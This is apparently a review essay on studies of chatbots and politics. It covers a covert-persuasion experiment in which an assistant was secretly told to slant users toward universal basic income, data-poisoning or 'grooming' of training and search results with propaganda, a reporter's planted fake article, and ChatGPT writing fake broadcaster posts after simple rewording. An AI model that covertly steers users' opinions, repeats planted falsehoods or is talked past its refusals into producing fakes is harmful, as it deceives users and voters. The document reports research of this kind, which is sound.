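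Part of the gap between the overt and covert effects may be due to fading. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, but a covert remark could have been weeks old by the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with a natural opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey. The estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 in this group, compared with 0.087 for openings in the previous seven days. The team added this analysis afterwards, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. Taken at face value, it suggests that fading accounts for another factor of two.

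The length of the argument is the obvious candidate to explain the remaining factor of about 2.6 between 0.14 and 0.36. A 54-word remark in a conversation about something else can't contain many facts, so the information-density account would predict a weak effect.

The models were persuasive enough to change opinions. In a separate survey experiment, one overt conversation about universal basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. Secrecy wasn't the main obstacle either, since a hidden slant can evidently change opinions when people are already discussing the subject at some length. During the first four weeks, the researchers secretly told the assistant to present social media favourably to some participants and even-handedly to others, and paid everyone to discuss social media with it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard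 deviations. Three weeks later 0.10 remained, and after nine weeks the effect was no longer detectable.

Velez and colleagues also checked whether people who got more of the covert argument were persuaded more. They used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings they would offer for it. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the first group was no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence that extra exposure has no effect. The covert group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations each, so if every conversation had the same effect, each shifted opinion by roughly 0.03 standard deviations. The comparison could not detect the effect of one extra conversation if it was that small. The experiment also doesn't show what effect ten or twenty conversations would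 have.

### What users noticed

Even with this restrained approach, people in the covert group agreed slightly more than users of the ordinary assistant that their assistant felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so most users probably noticed little or nothing. But all four were more than twice as large as the 0.05-point change in opinion about UBI, which suggests that a company that tried this would lose more goodwill than it gained in agreement.

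The only evidence of a commercial cost is what participants said. Those in the covert group sent about as many messages as everyone else and reported about the same trust in the assistant. The weekly payment may have kept them using it, whereas a dissatisfied customer outside the study could switch to another chatbot.

Outsiders could also discover a hidden instruction, because it has to affect what the chatbot writes. An auditor who regularly asked a chatbot the same questions could notice when its answers became more political. A chatbot that argued more often or more forcefully would persuade more people but would also be easier to spot.

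Persuasion was probably easier in this experiment than it would normally be. Politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas similar to UBI, so opinions don't divide neatly by party. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue. The payments and suggested topics also led to conversations that might not otherwise have happened.

Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately cautious, and the team did not train the models to be more persuasive or feed them biased sources, which a determined company could do. Participants had known the assistant for only four weeks and had agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive material. They were also somewhat more politically engaged than the average voter. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the covert effect was already small.

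The main limitation for misinformation is that the assistant gave slanted arguments about a policy and was not instructed to make false claims. Someone with a settled view of government spending can dismiss one sentence in favour of UBI, but might immediately believe a sentence giving the wrong voter registration deadline, because most people have no opinion about the deadline and no reason to argue. The GPT-3 propaganda experiment, in which a single short article greatly increased agreement with unfamiliar claims, is consistent with this. Brief remarks may therefore be weak only at changing opinions, though covert falsehoods should also be limited by how few conversations offer an opening for them.

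### Looking up political facts

*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with search engines, the most likely alternative for people looking for information. In the study, 1,147 British adults rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Ratings on the other two topics measured how much people's answers changed without research.

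Doing research with either tool made people believe true statements more and false ones less, and the two tools worked about equally well. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for users of the other tool.

The equivalence is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The estimated benefit of researching a topic was 0.26 in the statistical model's units, and the estimated advantage of chatbots over search was 0.02, with a margin from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat any difference under 0.05 as negligible. The margin covers the whole range from −0.05 to 0.05, as they point out, but it would have to fit inside that range to show that the difference is negligible. The result is compatible with chatbot users learning about a third less than search users, or about half more. It does make a large harm from ordinary chatbots unlikely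 on these topics.

In separate experiments with 1,711 people, the team told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to be sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the user already thought. Neither instruction changed what people learned, compared with ordinary GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the large persuasion effects found in other studies. One possible reason is that the main measure here was whether people could tell true statements from false ones. The researchers had balanced the statements politically, so a chatbot that pushed someone toward one side might have made that side's true and false statements both more believable, leaving the gap between them unchanged. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also found little difference in political opinions. People who set out to check facts may also steer the conversation more than people who have been told to discuss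 their views.

All four topics had been in the news for years, so there was plenty of reliable material both for training the models and for search engines to find. The trial therefore tested chatbots in a favourable information environment. Chatbots have much less reliable material to draw on when someone asks why the mayor resigned last night, or asks in a language with few news sites.

### Persuasive style without instructions

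Ordinary assistants may influence people without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), five models answered simulated users whose opening questions came from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked every answer for 40 persuasive techniques and found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657. The same kind of check found at least one in 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the original posts.

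The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because the study counts so much as a technique. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of the models' answers, followed by "framing" at 34.3%. Almost any explanation that gives reasons contains a logical appeal, and an answer that avoided all 40 techniques would often be worse. Many Reddit comments are also only a line or two long, which leaves less room for techniques. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that identifying a technique doesn't show that a message persuades anyone, and no real users took part.

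The audit is more informative about style. People on Reddit relied more on negative emotions and personal experience, while the models relied on reasons and evidence. When told to be persuasive, the models used more logical appeals and especially more framing, and invitations to reflect nearly disappeared, falling by 17.6 percentage points. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that studies designed to make models as persuasive as possible show little about how those models influence people in everyday conversations.

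Whether chatbots' everyday style shifts opinions depends on whether their answers consistently lean in one direction. In the British trial, people agreed somewhat more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones after researching a topic, but the change was about the same whether they had used a chatbot or a search engine. On those issues, at least, the chatbots' reasoned tone did not seem to shift opinions further.

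### How often people raise politics

Company records give a rough idea of how often chatbot conversations offer an opening for political persuasion. Anthropic analysed a random sample of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from the last full week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% (roughly 1,275 conversations) concerned elections or voting, according to the company's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% (roughly 25), and requests that broke the company's election rules about 0.002% (roughly five). EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that 0.01% is the upper end of the margin of error, so the true share of requests for voting advice may be lower.

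Velez and colleagues found a similar rate on their own platform, where about 0.7% of conversations were about the midterm elections. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, so a covert campaign on either subject would have had far fewer opportunities than the one on UBI.

The share of conversations that counts as political depends heavily on the definition. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026, found that only about half a percent of American conversations were primarily about politics, about the same share as home furnishing. The 5.75% figure includes any conversation that touches on politics. Only 3% of the political conversations in the analysis ended in advice or a recommendation.

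A share of conversations also understates the share of people. The covert group in the UBI experiment had about 65 conversations each over eight weeks. If elections came up in 0.51% of conversations and these were spread evenly, 28% of people with that many conversations would raise the subject at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.0051)^65 ≈ 0.28

Some users talk about politics constantly, so the conversations are not spread evenly and the real share must be lower. The same calculation for voting advice gives well under 1%.

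Surveys also suggest that a minority of voters, though not a tiny one, consult chatbots for political information. After the British general election of July 2024, Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters. Of those who used chatbots, 32% said they had used them to look up politics or current affairs during the campaign, which is 13% of all eligible voters. On a different question in the same survey, about sources of political information in the previous four weeks, the figure was 9%. In an American poll from May 2026, 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*). Many more would probably see AI summaries above their search results without choosing to.

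### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Velez and colleagues accept that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots for more things, including elections. The November 2026 midterms were an early test. On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections or voting was about ten times what it had been in late September. In the weeks before the 2024 presidential election, election-related activity had reached just over 1% of use across the company's products, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*. Part of the difference between the two elections doesn't reflect growth, because the 2026 figure covers only Election Day, when use is likely to be higher than over several weeks.

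Persuasion works differently when the user brings up the election, because there is no need to wait for an opening and the conversation can last much longer than a passing remark. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT in September (NPR, *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, 2026). ChatGPT said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates using criteria he chose. Other chatbots have been more direct. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor and asked Claude for strategic options. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another Democrat, Nithya Raman.

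In both cases the voter supplied the goal and the chatbot helped to pursue it. Such conversations may do more to make people confident in their views than to change them. Rafael Batista, a researcher interviewed by NPR, worries that a chatbot will pick out whatever supports a person's existing leanings, leaving them more certain without having learned much. This might do little to change who wins, but it could still entrench a false belief that the user already held.

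In a poll of 1,000 American adults in April 2026, 63% were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, and 56% said they never used one to learn about politics (Verasight, *Views on AI in elections*, 2026). People who do discuss politics with chatbots tend to follow it closely, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

These reasons for calm are much weaker for obscure contests. Anthropic found that most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Someone who follows national politics closely may know nothing about the candidates for county judge. Earlier experiments found larger effects when people knew little about the choice, and the biggest shift in the election studies concerned a local ballot measure.

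If 15% of voters asked a chatbot about a judicial race, and slanted answers changed the vote of one in ten of them, one candidate's share would rise by 1.5 percentage points, which could decide a close race. This would require most of the chatbots' answers to favor the same candidate. Competing companies have little reason to arrange that, but it could happen by accident if all their models rely on the same few web pages about the candidates.

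The covert arguments about UBI seemed to lose much of their force within a week. Such fading also offers less protection here, because someone who consults a chatbot on Election Day may vote an hour later.

Chatbots could also do some good in elections. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. Those who used a purpose-built chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported stronger intentions to vote and warmer feelings toward supporters of the other party.

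Unlike that chatbot, which drew on chosen sources, a general assistant has to use whatever it can find. When Johnson asked about immigration, ChatGPT replied that one Senate candidate had published little detail on the subject and that it had therefore avoided guessing the candidate's position. A less careful answer would have given the party's typical position instead, and a voter with no other coverage of the race would have had trouble recognizing it as a guess.

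## Audits of deployed chatbots

In an audit, researchers put a fixed set of questions to publicly available chatbots and score the answers. Because they have already looked up the facts, they can catch errors that users may miss, such as a wrong guess about an obscure candidate in an election. Recent audits report failure rates from 5% to 90%. Chatbots do differ from one another, but much of that range comes from which questions the researchers asked and what they counted as a failure.

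### How an audit arrives at its number

Chatbots rarely make errors about events that many news outlets have covered. Sadeghi (2025) reports in *AI and Data Voids* that when NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, asked leading chatbots about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, all but DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. An audit made up of such questions would find almost no errors, far fewer than an audit of last week's hoaxes, though neither would use a random sample of what people ask.

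A chatbot's answer also depends on how the prompt is worded. NewsGuard uses three styles of prompt, which it calls innocent, leading and malign. For the claim that the small-town mayor took a bribe, an innocent prompt would be "Did the mayor take a bribe?", a leading prompt would be "Why did the mayor take a bribe?", and a malign prompt would tell the chatbot to write a news report about the bribe. In FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the researcher Joseph Bodnar describes a separate test in which chatbots cited more Russian propaganda each time the questions became more biased.

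Critics say that leading and malign questions are designed to provoke errors. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that real users include people with fixed assumptions and people who want to spread falsehoods. That justifies testing innocent, leading and malign questions, but not giving each a third of the weight in an average. Suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood in response to 10% of innocent questions, 30% of leading ones and 60% of malign ones. The equally weighted average is 33%. If 90% of real questions were innocent, 9.9% leading and 0.1% malign, the rate for real questions would be 12%.

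Researchers also have to decide how to score a refusal. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) sorted 450 answers into three groups. By the published percentages, 217 debunked the false claim, 82 gave no useful response and 151 repeated the claim. NewsGuard reported a failure rate of 33%. Counting the 82 refusals as failures would have raised it to 52%, and excluding them would have raised it to 41%.

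Trends in the failure rate can be misleading for the same reason. In August 2025 NewsGuard's rate was 35%, almost unchanged, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. But The Decoder reports that refusals fell from 31% to zero over the previous year. With no refusals, about 65% of answers must have debunked the claim, compared with 48% in March. The two audits used different claims, so this isn't firm evidence of improvement, but the failure rate alone would hide any improvement.

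The definition of failure can matter even more. In a test by the company Forum AI, 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026).

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor who asks only once might catch a rare mistake or miss a common one. This matters more for a claim about how one chatbot handles one topic than for an average over hundreds of questions.

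Audit results also depend on when the test is run. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading and warns that repeating a test weeks later will probably give different results, because by then reporters have published corrections and companies have changed their systems.

### Two audits of the Pravda network

All these choices matter in a dispute over the Pravda network, a group of websites that pose as news outlets and republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published about 3.6 million articles that year, but few people read them. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

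The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that a network with so much output and so few readers was probably producing content for machines. The nonprofit called this tactic LLM grooming.

The evidence that the Pravda network was intended to influence AI models is mostly indirect. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But he was promoting his own methods, and he is better known for his own fake news sites than for the Pravda network.

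NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. When its analysts asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten answered as if he had banned it, although Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media app, had never been available in Ukraine. NewsGuard concluded that the network had "infected" Western AI tools.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) checked this conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* In Manchester and Bern, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions. They adapted five from NewsGuard's report. Three covered well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and five covered obscure claims that they had found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

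| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 45 (15 claims in three styles) | 13 |
| Times each chatbot got each question | 1 | 8 (4 in each city) |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that supported the false claim | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

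The two audits' results differ much less on how often chatbots linked to Pravda sites than on how often they endorsed false claims. Answers about the three well-known claims contained no Pravda links. Of the 320 answers to the other ten questions, 34 (10.6%) contained one, which is close to NewsGuard's figure.

Question wording probably explains much of the difference between the two audits' results. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and requested a yes or no, which invites a chatbot to check the claim. NewsGuard asked why he had banned it, which assumes the ban happened, and wrote another third of its questions as if they came from people trying to spread the falsehood.

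Differences in scoring probably explain some of the rest. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a claim with only a word of caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. An answer that described "conflicting reports" could therefore fail NewsGuard's audit but pass theirs. About ten of the answers with Pravda links in their study were of this kind.

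They also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers as failures even when those answers had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules classify such answers as "debunk", so if this is true, its analysts broke their own rules. Outsiders can't check this without the full set of questions and answers, which Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard did not publish.

The choice of chatbots may have contributed to the gap. Inflection's Pi (57%) and Perplexity (47%) repeated the most false claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, and Alyukov and colleagues tested neither. But ChatGPT repeated 40% of the claims in that audit, so those two chatbots can't account for the whole gap. The second test also came almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published rebuttals of some of the same claims, and chatbots could have found those rebuttals when they searched.

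### Grooming or data voids?

Neither audit establishes what caused the false answers. Even in NewsGuard's data, at most 56 of the 151 false answers linked to a Pravda article, and a chatbot instructed to write up a false claim can do so even if the claim was not in its training data or search results.

Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming should produce Pravda links on all kinds of questions. They found the links almost only on narrow questions, where a search turns up little else, and concluded that data voids were the more likely cause. They argue that a user will see a Pravda falsehood only if they ask something very specific about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards also fail.

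Their own figures complicate this explanation. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, Grok gave six, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. All four faced the same gaps in coverage, so how Copilot searches or picks its sources must also matter. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, without linking to a Pravda site in any of them. Only four answers in the study used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

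Gemini may have been guessing, since its verdicts differed in 17% of comparisons between repeats of the same question, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots probably didn't invent their false answers, because several made the same mistakes and different models are unlikely to invent the same thing. That argument is weak for yes-or-no questions, because two chatbots that guess at random will agree half the time.

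The two explanations are also compatible, because grooming is one way to fill a data void. Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's March report, gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a nonexistent Danish pilot whom Russian state media reported killed in Ukraine in January 2025. The name had previously belonged online to an obscure 19th-century immigrant, so the invented story had almost no competition, and several chatbots repeated it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish and doesn't seek out neglected topics. This is evidence that the network doesn't target data voids deliberately, but it can still fill many of them by accident because it republishes so indiscriminately.

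One person can also fill a void on purpose. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, spent about 20 minutes writing a fake article that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, a subject no reliable source had covered. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating the ranking as fact, according to The Donut (2026).

Researchers could separate the effect of the network from the effect of missing coverage in several ways:

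- They could ask the same questions with web search switched off. If models trained after a claim appeared endorse it more often than models trained before, the falsehood has probably entered through training.
- They could add equally obscure false claims that nobody has ever published. If chatbots endorse these just as often, the network is not to blame.
- They could publish harmless inventions on one page, on a hundred pages or on ten thousand. Grooming by volume predicts that more pages produce more errors. If one page works as well as ten thousand, the void explains the result.
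- They could publish accurate articles on some neglected topics and leave the false ones online. If the errors stop, the lack of good coverage was a necessary part of the cause.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on documents that gave false answers to a factual question. With enough of these documents, the models chose the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time when asked directly. In a game that depended on the same fact, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on true documents. Grooming through training is therefore possible in a laboratory, but a direct question can make the damage look larger than it is in use. A real propagandist would also have to get past the developer's filters. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed the Pravda network's sites from its training data to guard against grooming.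 The network's falsehoods could still reach the training data through Wikipedia, where DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found articles that cited the network.

The evidence on filling voids is more direct. In a study by Morgan Wack and other researchers, models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Fact-checkers may pick claims that are easier to refute, so their work may not account for the whole gap. In another experiment, models became much more accurate when researchers gave them summaries of relevant fact-checks by the American site PolitiFact (Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*).

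Blocking the Pravda network seems to help less. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other Russian propaganda sources. Overall, the evidence supports data voids as an explanation of where chatbots go wrong, but it is unknown whether millions of extra articles make the errors more frequent.

### NewsGuard's follow-ups in 2026

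For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims of various kinds. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

A second follow-up, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), tested only the free version of Claude, in late April, on ten pro-Kremlin and ten pro-Iranian propaganda claims. By then the Pravda network had grown to nearly 300 active sites and had published 6.3 million articles in 2025.

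Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to innocent and leading questions, and in two of ten answers to malign ones. It cited the Russian state broadcaster RT and three Pravda sites. NewsGuard called this a sharp deterioration, because Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in only 4% of answers to non-malign questions over seven earlier audits. On pro-Iranian claims, Claude failed in four of 20 answers to non-malign questions and in none of its answers to malign ones.

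The samples are too small to establish much of a trend. Three failures in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. In May 2025 Claude gave false information in three of 45 answers about the Pravda network's claims, and the difference between that and five of 30 could easily be due to chance.

When asked about a report that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had deserted while receiving medical treatment in France, Claude wrongly attributed it to the French magazine *Le Point*. The story came from a video with a fake *Le Point* logo, and Claude had relied on a Pravda site that repeated it.

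Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that publicity might be making the problem worse. Search engines tend to rank a page higher when other sites link to it, so articles that link to Pravda sites to expose them may help chatbots find those sites.

### Chatbots, search results and AI summaries

People who don't ask a chatbot will probably use a search engine, so an audit of chatbots alone can't show whether people would be better off without them. NPR compared the two in a test published on 30 August 2026. NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had promoted since December 2025, and NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, although it was Russia that had shelled it. All six chatbots recognized the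 false premise.

Abu-Fadel reports that the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers (6.7%). The search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). NPR counted a page as a failure only if its relevant links offered nothing but false information, so a page with one good link and several bad ones passed, even though a hurried reader might open a bad one. This lenient standard for search engines makes the chatbots' lower failure rate more convincing, although 30 questions is a small sample and each chatbot answered each question once.

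AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links beneath them, although they still debunked most of the narratives. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Far more people use Google, so the average for all summaries probably understates how well the ones most people see performed. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers NPR marked as failures still gave useful context.

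Chatbots' sources can be a problem even when their answers are right. Meta AI also attributed the story about 20,000 deserters to *Le Point*, months after Claude did. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis studied Google's summaries and found that the cited pages did not support about 11% of the factual claims. These claims may still be true, but readers can't confirm them by following the links.

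Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, came closer to testing whether a correction fills a void. From February it asked chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after publishing its own articles about them. In five months it recorded 39 major errors. Some chatbots later corrected themselves, but others kept giving misinformation after the fact-check was online, so one accurate article doesn't always fix the answer. The 39 errors are a count, not a rate, so they can't be compared with NPR's 12 failures in 180.

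### Voter guides with the wrong district

Most election questions don't involve a propagandist. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, published on 24 October 2026, *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots to write guides for addresses in every American county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026). It analysed more than 3,000 guides, roughly one per county, so most addresses probably went to only one chatbot.

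In this test, 48% of the guides did not say which congressional district the address was in. This is the test's best-known number, but Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, presented this omission rate as an error rate. Of the guides that did name a district, 22% named the wrong one, so out of every 100 guides, about 48 named no district, 11 named the wrong one and 41 named the right one. Omitting the district makes a guide less useful, but naming the wrong one can lead voters to study candidates they can't vote for.

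The ranking of chatbots also depends on how omissions are counted. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, mainly because they usually named no district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five.

Some chatbots listed Senate races that did not exist. Others copied errors from websites that were largely AI-generated. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited a site that put the county in the wrong district. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had used it, and fixed the mistake. The error came from a data void, not malice. Few sites list every race for every address, so a chatbot can end up relying on a hobbyist's page.

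Simpler questions produced fewer errors. The nonprofit States United collected 497 answers to basic voting questions in six swing states in September and October 2025. CyberScoop reports factual errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. During the study, Google began replacing many of its written summaries with lists of links, according to States United's *AI and Elections*, so the 6.9% figure no longer describes what Google's users see.

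A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that in October 2026, 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, but only 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline (Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), summarising a report by NPR). Claude was wrong on about one voting question in three and ChatGPT on one in ten, though their developers disputed parts of the findings. A voter's chance of getting a wrong answer can therefore differ a lot from the average, depending on the chatbot.

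### Fake news on request

An audit can also test whether a chatbot will write a falsehood for someone who knows it is false. In August 2026, the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI to create posts that looked like they came from real broadcasters and contained one of eight false claims, such as that the German chancellor had resigned.

Three of the four complied and Meta AI refused, according to Notebookcheck. Copilot added a visible label saying that AI had made the image. ChatGPT produced most of the fakes immediately and the rest after simple rewording, and its results were the most convincing. Jordan News' *Investigation Flags ChatGPT on Fake News*, which appears to describe the same test, reports that ChatGPT once refused to write a misleading article but still made the accompanying fake image.

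CORRECTIV tested only the production of falsehoods, so its results give no reason to think that an ordinary user who asks whether the chancellor has resigned would get a false answer.

### From wrong answers to misled people

To estimate how many people a chatbot's error reaches, researchers need to know how many ask the question, and survey estimates differ. Wilkins cites a Pew survey from October 2026 in which 8% of US voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information. Schaul and Duncan cite a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI for this. The question in the second survey may have led people to count AI summaries in search results.

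If each of these people asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead them, about 0.5% of voters would receive such an answer based on Pew's figure and about 2.4% based on the other. The number of people exposed therefore differs about fivefold for the same audit result. Neither estimate accounts for whether people believed the answer, already knew the right date or checked an official website.

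The uncertainty is even greater for foreign propaganda. Very few people may ask about biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, but thousands might ask about a fake video on the day it spreads, when reliable coverage is scarcest. Only the chatbot companies have the records that would show how often this happens. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregate figures.

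## Comparisons between languages

Most of the audits described so far questioned chatbots in English. The same chatbot may answer differently when asked about the same event in Russian, Mandarin or Hindi, and since 2023 researchers have studied how often those answers are worse.

### How the language of a question changes the answer

A chatbot with web search usually turns a Russian question into a Russian search query, and the search engine returns mainly Russian-language pages. If state broadcasters wrote most of the Russian-language pages on the subject, most of the passages in the model's input will come from them.

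The language of a question also affects the answer when the chatbot doesn't search. In the training text, Russian words appeared mostly next to other Russian words, so the model's answer to a Russian question depends more on what people have written in Russian. Text in other languages still has an influence, because a model carries much of what it learns in one language over to others.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested the effect of training text on Llama 2, an open model trained on little Chinese text. They trained it further on government-scripted Chinese news articles, then asked it about China's leaders, institutions and political system. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model said yes when asked whether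 China was an autocracy, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. Training on other articles from state-controlled media, or on ordinary Chinese web pages, had a weaker effect.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that the experiment may overstate the effect on commercial models, because documents seen late in training influence a model more.

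Retrieved pages can shift answers too. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and gave them passages from state media. Passages from one country's outlets moved the answers toward that country's claim, and those from English-language outlets aimed at foreigners moved them most. When the researchers mixed passages from all the countries that claimed a territory, a model's answers differed less between languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia.

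### NewsGuard's tests in Russian and Chinese

In January 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in seven languages. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, report these failure rates:

| Language | Failure rate | Difference from English (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 55.0% | +12.0 |
| Chinese | 51.3% | +8.3 |
| Spanish | 48.0% | +5.0 |
| German | 43.3% | +0.3 |
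| English | 43.0% | – |
| Italian | 38.7% | −4.3 |
| French | 34.3% | −8.7 |

Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the results in Russian and Chinese to poor sources and state-controlled narratives. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 300 answers per language, or 30 from each chatbot. With samples of that size, a gap of up to about eight points could be due to chance, so only Russian is clearly different from English. The Chinese and French results are borderline. Chatbots did worse in Chinese than in English and better in French, by about the same amount, so state propaganda can't be the only thing that makes languages differ.

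These rates also count non-answers as failures, so if chatbots refuse more often in Russian, part of the gap reflects caution.

A newer NewsGuard test counted only answers that repeated a false claim. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, put ten pro-China falsehoods to 11 chatbots in both English and Mandarin. On innocent and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the falsehood 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. With 220 answers in each language, this gap is close to the limit of what chance could produce. The results for individual chatbots are much less certain because they rest on so few answers. Meta AI's rate rose from 10% in English (two answers) to 25% in Mandarin (five answers). ChatGPT, Gemini and Pi repeated the falsehoods more often in English.

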